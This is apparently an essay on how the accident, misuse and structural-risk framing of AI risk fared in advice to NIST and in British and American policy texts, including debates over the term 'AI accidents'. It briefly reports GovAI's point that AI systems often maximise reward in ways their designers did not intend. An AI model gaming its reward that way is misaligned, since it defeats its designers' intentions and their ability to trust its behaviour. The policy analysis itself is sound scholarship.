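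They illustrated these failures with twelve invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real incidents. In one, a company programs its driverless taxis to slow down for human faces. When city buses start carrying advertisements with Bruce Springsteen's face, the taxis stop short near the buses, causing thousands of collisions. In another, the managers of a chip factory tell their software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats and destroys the chip-making machines, each worth over $100 million, because the packaging line can't have unplanned outages if there are no chips to package. In a third, software sends ambulances all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day. The dispatchers notice but do not intervene, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out well before.

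Some of the scenarios could easily go under a different heading. In one, an American missile-defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese commanders see these on radar, believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. Arnold and Toner classified this as a robustness failure, whereas Belfield put a very similar "flash war" under structure seven months later. In another scenario, insurgents steal the code of a US Air Force targeting system and paint patterns on school buses that the system will take for enemy vehicles. The insurgents intend harm, but Arnold and Toner also classified this as a robustness failure, presumably because the system malfunctioned, whatever the cause.

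The brief treats structure as a cause of accidents. Arnold and Toner listed five risk factors, the first of which is competitive pressure. The others are system complexity, speeds too fast for human intervention, untrained or distracted users, and the use of one model in many places at once. They wrote that companies, militaries and governments are more likely to deploy faulty systems or cut corners on testing when they could otherwise fall behind. Their example was the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning but which Boeing rushed to develop to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Arnold and Toner were applying the structural perspective to an accident, much as the 2019 article had done with the Uber crash, but they did not give it a name. In an endnote they quoted Robert Work, the defence official whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had quoted on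 autonomous weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had complained that policy concentrates on the last step before the harm. Arnold and Toner looked further back when they explained accidents, but less so when they proposed remedies. They wanted the government to collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as it does in aviation, and perhaps to make some reporting compulsory. They asked for more money for safety research, and for standards and testing, including a national testbed that NIST would create. They also advised working with other countries, possibly even China, which faces the same accident risks. None of these measures deals directly with competitive pressure, although compulsory reporting and shared standards might reduce it.

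### NIST's request and the Berkeley reply

NIST began by publishing a request for information in the summer of 2021, which already covered much of what outsiders would later urge on the agency. The request proposed that the framework consider "unintentional, unanticipated, or harmful outcomes" from intended uses, secondary uses and misuses of AI. It also listed "harmful outcomes from misuse of the AI" among the things that affect whether people can trust an AI system. NIST had therefore named misuse, and described something close to accidents, before any of these groups commented.

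Several of the replies came from people who wanted NIST to take AI safety research more seriously. Englander and Wang (2021), for example, urged the agency to seek out the AI safety research community itself. The fullest of these replies came in September from six researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) asked NIST to keep considering harm to society as a whole, and divided it into three areas:

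- risks to democracy and security, such as disinformation and extremism
- risks to human rights and wellbeing, including environmental and public health risks
- global catastrophic risks

The three areas are divided by what gets hurt, but the last one contains something close to the 2019 split. Barrett and colleagues described global catastrophic risks as including risks to large numbers of people from "AI accidents, misuse, or unintended impacts". The first two terms match the 2019 split. "Unintended impacts" takes the place of structure, but it is much vaguer, since accidents are also unintended and the phrase doesn't suggest competition or incentives. A NIST official reading it would not have learned that there was a separate argument about structure to consider.

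The submission still contained part of the substance of that argument. Among near-term catastrophic risks, the Berkeley researchers mentioned the fear that AI could make nuclear war more likely by making nuclear forces less stable. This had been the leading example in the Lawfare article, but the researchers took it from a 2018 report by Geist and Lohn for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and did not cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Because more than one source described this danger, its appearance in the submission is poor evidence that the split was spreading.

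Barrett and colleagues gave their most practical advice on misuse. They worried that NIST would concentrate on what developers intend their systems to do, when general-purpose systems such as the language model GPT-3 can do many things that no developer planned. They recommended a method from cybersecurity, in which engineers write down "misuse cases" or "abuse cases" alongside the intended uses. Each case describes an outsider or an authorised user misusing the system, maliciously or by accident. Most people who used the three-way split would have called the unintentional cases accidents rather than misuse.

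They also warned NIST that organisations may overlook some of the worst risks. Systemic risks, usually meaning harms across a whole society or economy, can seem outside any one organisation's responsibility, and a voluntary framework gives it limited reason to see them differently. They suggested combining the framework with measures such as audits, standards and certification before deployment in high-risk settings. This is close to the 2019 recommendation that policymakers work on norms and institutions as well as individual behaviour.

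### A passage that came and went

In December 2021 NIST published a concept paper for the framework. One short passage went further than anything in NIST's request. It described the difficulty of evaluating effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", and recommended attention to catastrophic risks to society and to "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Three months earlier, Barrett and colleagues had asked for guidance on low-probability and systemic risks, so they may have partly influenced the wording, but NIST had received advice from others too.

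In CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, Cambridge researchers quoted the passage in full, strongly agreed with it and asked NIST to keep it in the next version. They did not use the words "accident" or "misuse", although Belfield, their colleague at CSER, was using all three parts of the split to introduce students to AI governance at about this time. They had no obvious need for the split here, because NIST had already included the two things they most wanted to see, catastrophic risk and alignment.

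The response does contain ideas that belong under structure. The Cambridge researchers did not want NIST to count only physical harm to an individual as risk. For example, systems that recommend or select information might gradually change markets, democracies and the way people get their news. Such changes could be large but hard to detect in any one person's health, safety or rights. This is very similar to Dafoe's account of harms that are too diffuse to blame on anyone. The researchers also noted that the framework's four functions, which NIST called map, measure, manage and govern, might suggest that each group handles only its own risks. They proposed adding a fifth function, "share", for passing on information and good practice.

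NIST published its first full draft of the framework in March 2022, without the passage. In April, at least three organisations asked NIST to restore it. The Future of Life Institute (2022) recommended restoring the idea that AI systems might cause a catastrophe. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley (2022) suggested in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* that NIST insert the original wording into its section on the challenges of managing risk. GovAI made the same request a day later. The Berkeley group and GovAI also reminded NIST that its own 2012 guide to risk assessment already had a category for catastrophic effects.

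A few other comments suggest how people heard about NIST's draft. In *Comments on AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft*, Hilton (2022) told NIST that someone had recently recommended the draft to him, and he was very impressed with it. Sam Hilton was a research affiliate at CSER who had led the British government's team on civil nuclear safety. He also worked as secretariat to a group of British parliamentarians interested in future generations. He was therefore one of the outside advisers, but he also had experience inside government.

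In their April comments, Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley were more critical. They did not think the draft covered AI risks sufficiently, "especially systemic and societal risks". They could not tell whether a diagram of possible harms included those that arise when several AI systems interact, so they asked for a separate column for harm to society or the environment. They called interactions between systems societal impacts, whereas Belfield had used the word "structural". They were also concerned that products in many industries might rely on a single general-purpose model, so that one weakness could make them all fail together.

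### GovAI's submission of April 2022

GovAI, where the split began, had a good opportunity to present it to NIST when the agency asked whether its draft covered AI risks properly. Replying for GovAI in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) said it did not, because it neglected catastrophic risks, misuse and abuse, systemic risks, and risks specific to certain types of model. They did not cite the Lawfare article or Dafoe's essay.

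Schuett and Anderljung gave examples of misuse, such as using language models to write fake news or using a drug-discovery system to find new poisons. NIST's draft mentioned "unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data" under resilience and security, which they considered too narrow. They asked NIST to add "Misuse/Abuse" to the characteristics it used to classify risks, so that organisations would try to anticipate what malicious outsiders might do.

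The word "accident" appeared only in a footnote that defined "misuse" and "abuse". The footnote distinguished accidents from both by the user's intention, and misuse from abuse by whether the user has authorisation. On this definition a person cannot misuse a system by accident, but Barrett and colleagues had told NIST seven months earlier that a person could. Both groups thought NIST should do more about misuse.

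Structural risk appeared under the name "systemic risk", and its meaning had changed considerably. The main example was foundation models, large models that companies adapt for many purposes. If such a model had poor cybersecurity, the weakness could spread to every product built on it. Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to add this to its examples of harm. They said they were unsure how large systemic risks from AI already were, or what risk management could do about them.

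A weakness copied into many products can do great damage, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe had not mainly meant this by structural risk. A year earlier, Arnold and Toner had described almost the same problem, a flaw that makes any car in a self-driving fleet liable to crash, and had treated it as something that makes accidents worse. The structural question would be why so many companies came to depend on so few models, and whether competition gave them any choice. Schuett and Anderljung came closest to the structural perspective when they praised NIST for telling organisations to consider not deploying a dangerous system. They feared that organisations that had already spent heavily on developing unsafe systems would deploy them for that reason.

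They gave more space to alignment, and pointed out that AI systems often maximise their reward in ways their designers did not intend. They wanted NIST to add "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions" to its guiding principles, which were then fairness, accountability and transparency. For everyday use, they advised organisations to align a system with the intentions of its users or operators, which is easier to put into practice than aligning it with human values in general.

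Schuett and Anderljung recommended one existing alternative to NIST's classification, DeepMind's division into specification, robustness and assurance, which Arnold and Toner had used for accidents. They noted that it had become fairly popular and cited CSET's work as evidence. GovAI was therefore suggesting a competitor's scheme to an American agency, and that scheme has no category for structure or for most kinds of misuse.

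### What NIST published in January 2023

The finished text, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), does not classify risks by how they arise. NIST defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It built its account of the subject around seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
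- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Much of what other writers called accident risk falls under what NIST called reliability and safety. NIST described reliable systems as performing as required without failure, and safe systems as not endangering life, health, property or the environment. It recommended thorough simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down systems that depart from their intended function. It generally used the terms "failures", "incidents" and "adverse events".

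GovAI had asked NIST to make misuse a characteristic of its own. NIST did not, but it did change the phrase that GovAI had quoted. The draft had "unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data", and the final version has "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". GovAI's submission may not have caused the change, because NIST wrote a second draft in between and also held three workshops and many smaller meetings. Elsewhere NIST advised organisations to anticipate the risks of using a system beyond its intended purpose, as the Berkeley researchers had wanted since 2021.

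The people who asked NIST to cover catastrophic risk had more success. NIST wrote that where a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the risks can be managed sufficiently. This is in some ways stronger than the passage in the concept paper that was later dropped, which only asked organisations to consider such scenarios. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST declined to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so a company that does not believe its system could cause a catastrophe has no reason to stop.

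Alignment fared worst. It is not among the seven characteristics, and NIST had dropped the separate list of guiding principles to which GovAI had hoped to add it, folding fairness, accountability and transparency into the characteristics. The framework's introduction refers to aligning decisions about the design and use of AI with "intended aim and values", though this concerns the decisions people make rather than a powerful system that pursues the wrong goal.

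Parts of the text are compatible with the structural perspective. NIST described AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that society and human behaviour influence them, and wrote that risks can come from a system's social context and its interactions with other AI systems. It also said that organisations would need suitable incentives to manage risk well, and that the framework alone would not provide them. These are mainly incentives inside an organisation, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe had been more concerned with the pressure that organisations and countries put on one another.

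NIST also named the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, one of the Lawfare article's intended audiences, as a reason for its work on AI in general, along with an act of Congress and an earlier plan for technical standards. This connects the framework to the commission, but not the commission's recommendations to the three-way split.

### A sentence in the British strategy

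The British government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021. Under a heading about AI risk, safety and long-term development, it said that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes that such a system would mean for Britain and the world. The government thus named misalignment in its own policy three months before NIST's concept paper did something similar.

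The sentence fits the three-way split poorly. It does not describe the danger as an accident or as misuse, and "unforeseeable changes" is vague enough to cover the sort of social upheaval that Dafoe would have called structural. It also commits the government to very little beyond an attitude.

Advocates nevertheless found the British strategy's sentence useful, because an American official could more easily dismiss a worry that came only from a few university centres. By early 2022, CSER and Schuett and Anderljung had both quoted it to NIST as evidence that governments were concerned about such risks, and CSER had listed it under the views of "allied nations". Neither submission mentioned the 2019 article, which was written with American officials in mind.

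### Advice and official texts compared

The table lists outside advice first, then governments' own statements. For the British strategy and NIST's concept paper, it covers only the passages on long-term and catastrophic risk.

| Date | Author | Addressee | Accident | Misuse | Structure | Misalignment | 2019 article cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Arnold and Toner, CSET | US policymakers | Main subject | One paragraph | "Competitive pressure" as a cause of accidents | "Failures of specification", a type of accident | No |
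| September 2021 | Barrett and colleagues, UC Berkeley | NIST | "AI accidents" | "Misuse" and "misuse cases" | "Unintended impacts"; systemic risks | Difficulty of controlling advanced systems | No |
| Early 2022 | CSER | NIST | Not used | Not used | "Broader societal risks" | Asked NIST to keep "alignment" | No |
| April 2022 | Schuett and Anderljung, GovAI | NIST | In a footnote | Asked for "Misuse/Abuse" characteristic | "Systemic risks" | Asked for alignment principle | No |
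| September 2021 | UK government, National AI Strategy | Public | Not used | Not used | "Unforeseeable changes" | "Non-aligned" AGI | No |
| December 2021 | NIST, concept paper | Public, for comment | Not used | Not used | "Systemic" effects | "Alignment" of advanced AI | No |
| January 2023 | NIST, final framework | Organisations that build or use AI | Failures, incidents, safety | Four words in brackets | "Socio-technical" context | Not a characteristic | No |

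On the whole, the table shows misuse and accidents appearing in official papers more readily than structure. However, both ideas were common long before 2019, and NIST had included them in its request before the submissions arrived. The final framework covers unintended failures at length and misuse briefly, and nothing in its wording suggests that either idea came from people who used the split.

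Most of the advice already left out structure, at least in the 2019 sense. Of the four outside documents in the table, only CSET's brief discusses how competition leads people to take risks with safety. The Berkeley, Cambridge and GovAI submissions to NIST all cover harms to society, under three different names, but none mentions that rivalry between companies or countries might push careful people into dangerous choices, so NIST can hardly have rejected that argument from these groups.

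There may have been good reason for submissions to NIST to leave out structural risk. NIST was writing voluntary guidance for single organisations, and no single organisation can end a race. A foreign ministry or a regulator might have received different advice, so this one American framework doesn't show how governments in general would have responded to structural risk.

Misalignment was the more surprising case. The Lawfare article had not mentioned it, but by early 2022 it had appeared in a British strategy and an American concept paper, and research groups on both sides of the Atlantic were asking NIST to keep it. These groups pushed much harder for alignment than for structure, but NIST left alignment out of its seven characteristics.

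## Why the split suited policy readers

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote for policymakers, and there is a good case that the three-way split suited them. That case needs testing, because people advising governments mostly did not use the split. The strongest version rests on four claims. Governments already have some offices that prevent accidents and others that stop adversaries, so they could assign accident risk and misuse risk to existing offices. Structural risk resembles the problems of deterrence and arms control that security officials have worked on for decades. Officials can use the split without deciding whether or when human-level AI will arrive. The split is also short enough to fit into a briefing.

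### Safety offices and security offices

Nuclear power is a clear example of this division. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "safety" to mean preventing accidents and "security" to mean protecting against malicious acts, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. An IAEA factsheet lists theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and the illegal transfer of nuclear material under security. Safety engineers and security officers both protect people and the environment from radiation, but the engineers study what happens if a pump fails and the officers study who might want to break it.

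Governments often divide other dangers in the same way. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011), from the US Department of Homeland Security, groups 23 possible national emergencies into natural hazards, technological or accidental hazards, and adversarial threats. It lists a toxic chemical release as an accidental hazard if the chemical escapes from a plant, and as an adversarial threat if terrorists release it. Food contamination and radiation releases also appear under both headings.

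Different bodies often handle accidents and misuse, too. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious transport accidents, including the Uber crash of 2018. In 2019, the State Department had a bureau for nonproliferation, which worked to keep dangerous weapons and materials away from hostile states and terrorists. An official who hears "accident" or "misuse" can think of offices like these, with staff, budgets and methods that might carry over to AI. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a set of notes from 2019, tried this for accidents by applying best practices from nuclear safety policy to AI. The author later called it an interesting exercise that fell short of proper policy research.

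Britain publishes a list of who leads on each kind of emergency, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (UK Government, 2023). The table gives some of the lead bodies for prevention and response in England or across Britain.

| Emergency | Lead if nobody intended it | Lead if somebody did |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical release from an industrial site | Health and Safety Executive | Home Office, except for attacks on the water supply |
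| Transport accident or attack | Department for Transport | Home Office and Department for Transport |
| Loss of satellite services | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The same department and the Ministry of Defence |
| Food contamination | Food Standards Agency | Food Standards Agency |
| Loss of telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |

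Intent changes the lead in the first three rows but not in the last two, where the sector matters more. At the start of an emergency, nobody may know whether someone caused it on purpose. Britain therefore also prepares for consequences that many risks share "regardless of their cause", according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For example, a hospital whose computers have stopped working needs much the same help whether the cause was an attack or an accident. The register is the public version of the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Its July 2026 edition added cyberattacks on digital infrastructure and a mass computer outage like the one that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

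None of the 46 entries in the 2023 list of lead departments is for AI, although the government withheld a few types of risk for national security reasons. The Department for Transport would presumably lead after a driverless car crash, because it leads on car crashes. It is much less clear who would lead on a flaw in one model that hospitals, banks and carmakers all use. So the first claim is true of many harms AI might cause, but less so of AI itself.

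### Where structural risk would go

Suppose AI makes submarines easier to track, and a nuclear power starts to doubt that its forces would survive an attack. Several government bodies deal with part of this risk, but none is responsible for all of it. The transport board has no accident to investigate, and nobody has stolen or smuggled anything. The navy would take an interest, but it might well be buying the system that causes the problem, because navies want to track other countries' submarines. An arms control office could work on an agreement, but it can't make the other side sign.

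Structural risks within one country are somewhat better covered. If AI strengthens monopolies, a competition authority can act, and privacy regulators and labour ministries have duties that cover two of the other examples in the Lawfare article. Many bodies are therefore partly responsible for structural risk, but they mostly deal with its effects one at a time. None of them has the job of noticing that the same competitive pressure lies behind several of these effects.

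The methods that governments use to assess risk also make structure easy to miss. The American assessment of 2011 included only events "that have a distinct beginning and end". The Department of Homeland Security left out political, economic and social trends that might change the level of risk, though it said that future versions should include them. This rule would exclude most of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. The department also left out car accidents, as a chronic problem unrelated to national preparedness, which would have excluded the standard example of an AI accident too.

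In Britain, a department or another public body is responsible for each risk. It estimates the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form the risk could take, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). An official would find it hard to write such a scenario for AI's effect on deterrence, because the harm would be a war, which belongs under another heading, and AI would only have made the war more likely. The official responsible for that heading could in principle raise the estimate of its likelihood, but only after noticing the connection to AI.

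Governments can make room for slower dangers. The British risk register of 2023 highlighted several "chronic" risks, including climate change, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023). Climate change is one of the structural risks that Dafoe blamed on the combustion engine, so the register did cover a structural risk. When an emergency fits no department's remit, the Cabinet Office also advises the prime minister on which department should lead. But that procedure starts only once there is an emergency, which would be too late for much of the work on norms and institutions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted.

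### Deterrence and arms control

No office is obviously responsible for structural risk, but the idea may still be familiar to people who work on security. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of the "cybersecurity dilemma", a version of the security dilemma from international politics, in which one country takes steps to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. A country may break into a rival's networks just to learn what attacks are coming, but the rival can't easily tell this from preparation for an attack. Officials who know this problem need little persuasion that careful people can create danger without an accident or malice.

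The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the Lawfare article cites, depended on the same reasoning. A missile shield sounds defensive, but a country with a good enough shield could attack first without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to limit their defences and stay vulnerable to each other. The hardest part of the structural argument is that a technology can be dangerous because it works, and someone who understands why the treaty made sense has already accepted that.

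This is probably the strongest of the four claims, but it covers only part of structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count job losses, monopolies and the erosion of privacy as structural, and experience with deterrence helps little with them. An economics ministry might find these examples more familiar than the nuclear ones. The comparison with arms control could also make the solution look easier than it is. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a government can copy a computer program without outsiders noticing, and the same program may guide a delivery drone or a weapon.

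Familiarity could also do harm, because officials who hear that rivals are racing may decide to race harder. GeekWire reported that at a 2019 policy workshop, the law professor Ryan Calo called talk of an "AI race" poisonous and said it led to bad policy choices. The structural perspective is meant to encourage agreements that slow a race, but the same facts can support a request for a bigger budget.

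Writers could also make the argument without the three-way split. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) warned that the United States and China might rush to deploy AI cyberweapons without proper precautions, causing catastrophic malfunctions. The post, which summarised material from an anonymous comment to NIST, also mentioned "unintended uses and misuses", but it presented the race as a reason systems might fail and had no separate category for structure.

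### No date for human-level AI

In their Lawfare article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined AI broadly, as machines capable of sophisticated information processing. They made no prediction about human-level AI and wrote only that many more applications were likely in the coming years and decades. By contrast, the summary of Dafoe's 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference begins with superhuman AI, which it describes as likely within several decades in strategically important areas, and then covers existential risk.

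Someone writing for officials had good reason to leave out timelines for advanced AI. An argument about dates can take up a whole meeting, and the people who lose it may dismiss everything else. Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, reported on a policy meeting that had decided not to investigate exact timelines in more detail. The report concentrated on cybersecurity, near-term concerns about AI and cooperation in the period before AGI. Arnold and Toner were similarly cautious in 2021, and their invented accidents involved only technology that existed or soon would. They also gave a reason to act early that doesn't depend on AI getting much better. Airlines and stock exchanges still run on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, so the flawed models of 2020 could also remain in use for decades.

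But an official could accept all three categories without agreeing to anything about advanced AI. They could put driverless cars under accidents, deepfakes under misuse and unemployment under structure, and consider the subject covered. That is no problem for an adviser who wants better testing of ordinary systems, but one who fears extinction still has to raise that awkward subject later. Advisers may not have needed to avoid advanced AI anyway, since the British government mentioned AGI in its own strategy in 2021.

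### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

Sixteen months before the Lawfare article, Lee Sharkey had proposed a way to avoid the awkward question. In *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sharkey (2017) asked people concerned about AI safety to speak less of "AI risk" and more of "AI accidents". Sharkey expected the change to help with sceptics, newcomers, policymakers and AI researchers.

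Sharkey complained that people used "AI risk" in different senses. It could mean any danger from AI or the overall amount of danger, but many writers used it specifically for a catastrophic accident involving a superintelligent system. He found examples from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and Open Philanthropy. A sceptic who called "AI risk" nonsense might therefore be rejecting only the catastrophe, and still worry about smaller failures.

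The word "accidents" would put small failures and catastrophe on one scale. Sharkey's examples ran from a self-driving car crash and racist algorithms in the courts, through a household robot that is told "Cook something for dinner" and cooks the cat, to the paperclip maximiser. He thought people could get from the crash to the paperclips in small, believable steps. Those who stopped partway could still support research on preventing accidents. The word also rules out malice, so it does not bring to mind the evil robots of science fiction.

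Sharkey thought this might matter a lot in government. In a hierarchical organisation, officials may not bring up superintelligence because they could be ridiculed for it. If the agenda item is "AI accidents", however, large accidents are included unless someone argues for removing them. He presented this as a likely effect and cited no study of how officials talk about AI. He also wanted AI researchers to think like civil engineers, who talk about bridges collapsing and don't need a term as vague as "bridge risk".

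#### The objection about self-driving cars

A commenter replied that AI researchers already cared about accidents in the narrow sense, such as those involving self-driving cars, and might agree with the phrase because they had "something else in mind". The commenter compared this to a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and later returns to the bold one. Here the modest claim is that accidents are bad, and the bold one is the account of superintelligence given by Bostrom and others. In the commenter's view, speakers would get "fewer funny looks" only by muddling the two claims.

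Others had practical worries. One pointed out that robots constantly crash into things, so almost any robotics laboratory could call its work accident prevention and apply for the money. The commenter said this had happened in nanotechnology, when chemists relabelled their existing work. Students looking for papers on AI safety would also have trouble telling "robot mishaps" from the alignment problem. Another commenter feared that "accident" would eventually take on all the unwanted associations of "risk".

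Sharkey thought confusion with robotics was unlikely enough to risk. He argued that funders already disliked work on AGI, so a separate label would reduce its funding. If both kinds of safety research shared a name, he thought, money for research on ordinary systems was more likely to spill over into work on AGI than the reverse. He granted that the new phrase might take on the old unwelcome associations, but did not think this was a reason to give up on better wording. Someone suggested "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system" because "accidents" did not convey the scale of a disaster. Sharkey replied that this phrase invited the science-fiction reading he wanted to avoid.

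The commenter who brought up funding also doubted that work on ordinary AI would help much with AGI. If the same research prevents both the car crash and the catastrophe, it hardly matters which one an official has in mind when approving the grant. But if the commenter is right and the catastrophe needs different research, the official has agreed to fund something other than what the speaker meant, and the speaker may not find out until the money has gone to driverless cars. Sharkey's scale shows that the two failures can be described in similar terms, which isn't enough to show that they have a similar remedy.

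One critic thought "accident" was the wrong word because it made the problem sound like a bug that better programming could fix. Sharkey replied that his definition, taken from Amodei and colleagues, referred to poor design and was not limited to bugs. The critic answered that the word still suggests a departure from how a system normally behaves, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that its normal behaviour would be destructive. The critic has a point, since an official who hears "accident" in a meeting will probably not have the definition to hand.

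The three-way split has some of this trouble too, because its first category also uses the word "accident". But by naming misuse and structure alongside accidents, it makes readers less likely to think that accidents are the whole subject. Sharkey also knew there were other risks, and accepted that people who worked on those as well would need other terms.

### Other short schemes

The three words are easy to remember and fit on a slide. Most people can guess what an AI accident or the misuse of AI might be, but "structure" needs an example. The Lawfare article used the railways of 1914 to explain it. A briefing with room for only the three words would probably leave readers unsure what "structure" means.

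Brevity only partly explains the split's appeal, because there were several other short schemes. Sharkey had listed accidents, deliberate misuse and harms from the intended use of AI, such as mass unemployment, which he thought could come from failures of coordination. His list is very close to the 2019 split. The Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*, a programme page from a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, lists "accidents, misuses, and unintended consequences". Open Philanthropy's version put "harmful societal effects" third.

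The first two terms are nearly the same in all of these splits, and the third varies. This suggests that people found accidents and misuse to be natural categories, and that each writer then looked for a name for whatever remained. "Structure" was the most ambitious name because it came with a theory of how the harm arises. A busy reader can understand "unintended consequences" without learning such a theory.

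The terms "accident" and "misuse" may appeal to officials even without separate safety and security offices, because people commonly sort harms by intent. The political scientist Deborah Stone has described four kinds of story that people tell about the causes of a public problem: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. The textbook passage *Developing Causal Stories* explains that an accidental cause is a matter of fate or luck, such as a flood, while an intentional one involves someone who knowingly did harm. But Stone's accidents are nobody's fault, and a badly designed AI system usually has a designer. Critics of the word "accident" later took up this difficulty.

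### Authors, outlet and audience

The split may also have spread because most of the people who used it knew its authors or worked near them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked many colleagues for contributing to the ideas, and both OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute gave institutional support. People tend to use their colleagues' terms, and they would have done so here even if the split had been a poor fit for government.

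If the split had spread because it suited officials, advisers should have used it most when they wrote to officials. They used it mainly in talks and courses, and GovAI itself left it out of its submission to NIST. The written evidence therefore suggests that the split spread more through authors who knew one another than because it met officials' needs. This does not settle the question, since NIST was asking about a particular draft, and advisers may have used the split in private meetings that left no record.

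The effect of publication in Lawfare is harder to separate from how well the split suited the site's readers. They work on law and national security, which probably influenced the choice of examples, such as second-strike forces and Bob Work's remark about autonomous weapons. Publication there also gave people a short, free article to cite. Fewer security specialists would have seen it in a computer science journal. But the people known to have taken up the split were mostly AI governance researchers, who would very likely have read Dafoe wherever he published.

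Officials have left almost no evidence of what they thought of the split. Nobody appears to have published interviews or a survey about it, and the official texts that mention accidents or misuse do not credit it. The claim that the split spread because it suited policy readers is therefore an inference from its content. One comment under Sharkey's post is slightly closer to evidence. The writer, a public policy student who was used to funny looks when mentioning AI risks, planned to try the term "AI accidents" on fellow students, but there is no record of the result.

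OODA Loop's *"AI Accidents" framework from the Georgetown University CSET*, written for companies by the research director of a private advisory firm, shows what one practical reader took from the language of accidents in CSET's 2021 brief. It welcomed the brief and urged firms to log their own AI accidents and incidents. It repeated all three types of failure and retold the chip factory story, although it got the software's goal wrong. But it mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX only as a case of poor interface design, and left out the competitive pressure that Arnold and Toner had used the plane to illustrate.

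## Objections from AI safety researchers: blame, intent and overlap

Some AI safety researchers objected to the terms of the three-way split, for two separate reasons. Sam Clarke, writing with Jess Whittlestone in about January 2022, thought people had begun to treat structure as a kind of risk, when Zwetsloot and Dafoe had mainly meant it as a way of looking at any risk. David Krueger objected to the word "accident", which he thought excused developers who knew about a danger and went ahead anyway. Both discussed the 2018 Uber crash, which is a harder case than either acknowledged.

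### What share of the risk is structural

Clarke and Whittlestone broadly agreed with the Lawfare article. They wrote because they had seen forum posts use "structural risk" for several different ideas. The ambiguity did little harm if a writer only wanted to show that technology can hurt people without malice or incompetence, but it mattered when someone wanted to say what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much effort that part deserves.

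Their avalanche analogy, in which the steepness of the trails matters more than any one hiker, also helps explain why the proportion is so hard to state. An avalanche needs both a steep slope and a disturbance, so nobody can sensibly say that the slope caused 60% of the avalanche and the hikers 40%.

Clarke and Whittlestone suggested that it makes more sense to ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with doing something else. The answers don't have to add up to 100%, because two measures might each prevent the same harm. They accepted that a writer could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warned that its boundaries would be vague.

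They still found it useful to name two groups of risk that the structural perspective brings out. The first is "AI risks with structural causes", such as a crash that happens because a company has traded safety for performance. This group also includes some scenarios in which people gradually hand control to AI systems. The second is "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", where AI need not be involved in the final harm. For example, AI might speed up biotechnology research that somebody then uses to do a lot of damage. Or AI might make misinformation so easy to produce that people no longer trust what they read, which would make it harder to respond together to a crisis. Clarke and Whittlestone mentioned, as a possible precedent, that a lack of sources trusted by both American parties may have made people more reluctant to accept vaccines and masks during the Covid-19 pandemic.

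These groups follow the two questions in the Lawfare article, and they overlap with accidents and misuse. The biotechnology example includes a malicious user, while AI could weaken nuclear deterrence without anyone being malicious or incompetent. The grouping is still practical because it is usually easier to tell whether an AI system did the final damage than whether incentives were the main cause. A regulator of AI products could do something about the first group, but much of the second would fall to people who work on biosecurity or arms control.

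### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

Krueger liked the distinction between these two groups and hoped others would adopt it. In a comment under the post, he objected to Clarke and Whittlestone's statement that the Uber crash could be "well-described" as an accident risk. They had written that Uber's engineers disabled an emergency brake so the car would not look worse than its competitors. Krueger found it hard to imagine that the engineers did not realise this would probably make the cars less safe. He thought they had put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it made little difference or that their jobs left them no choice.

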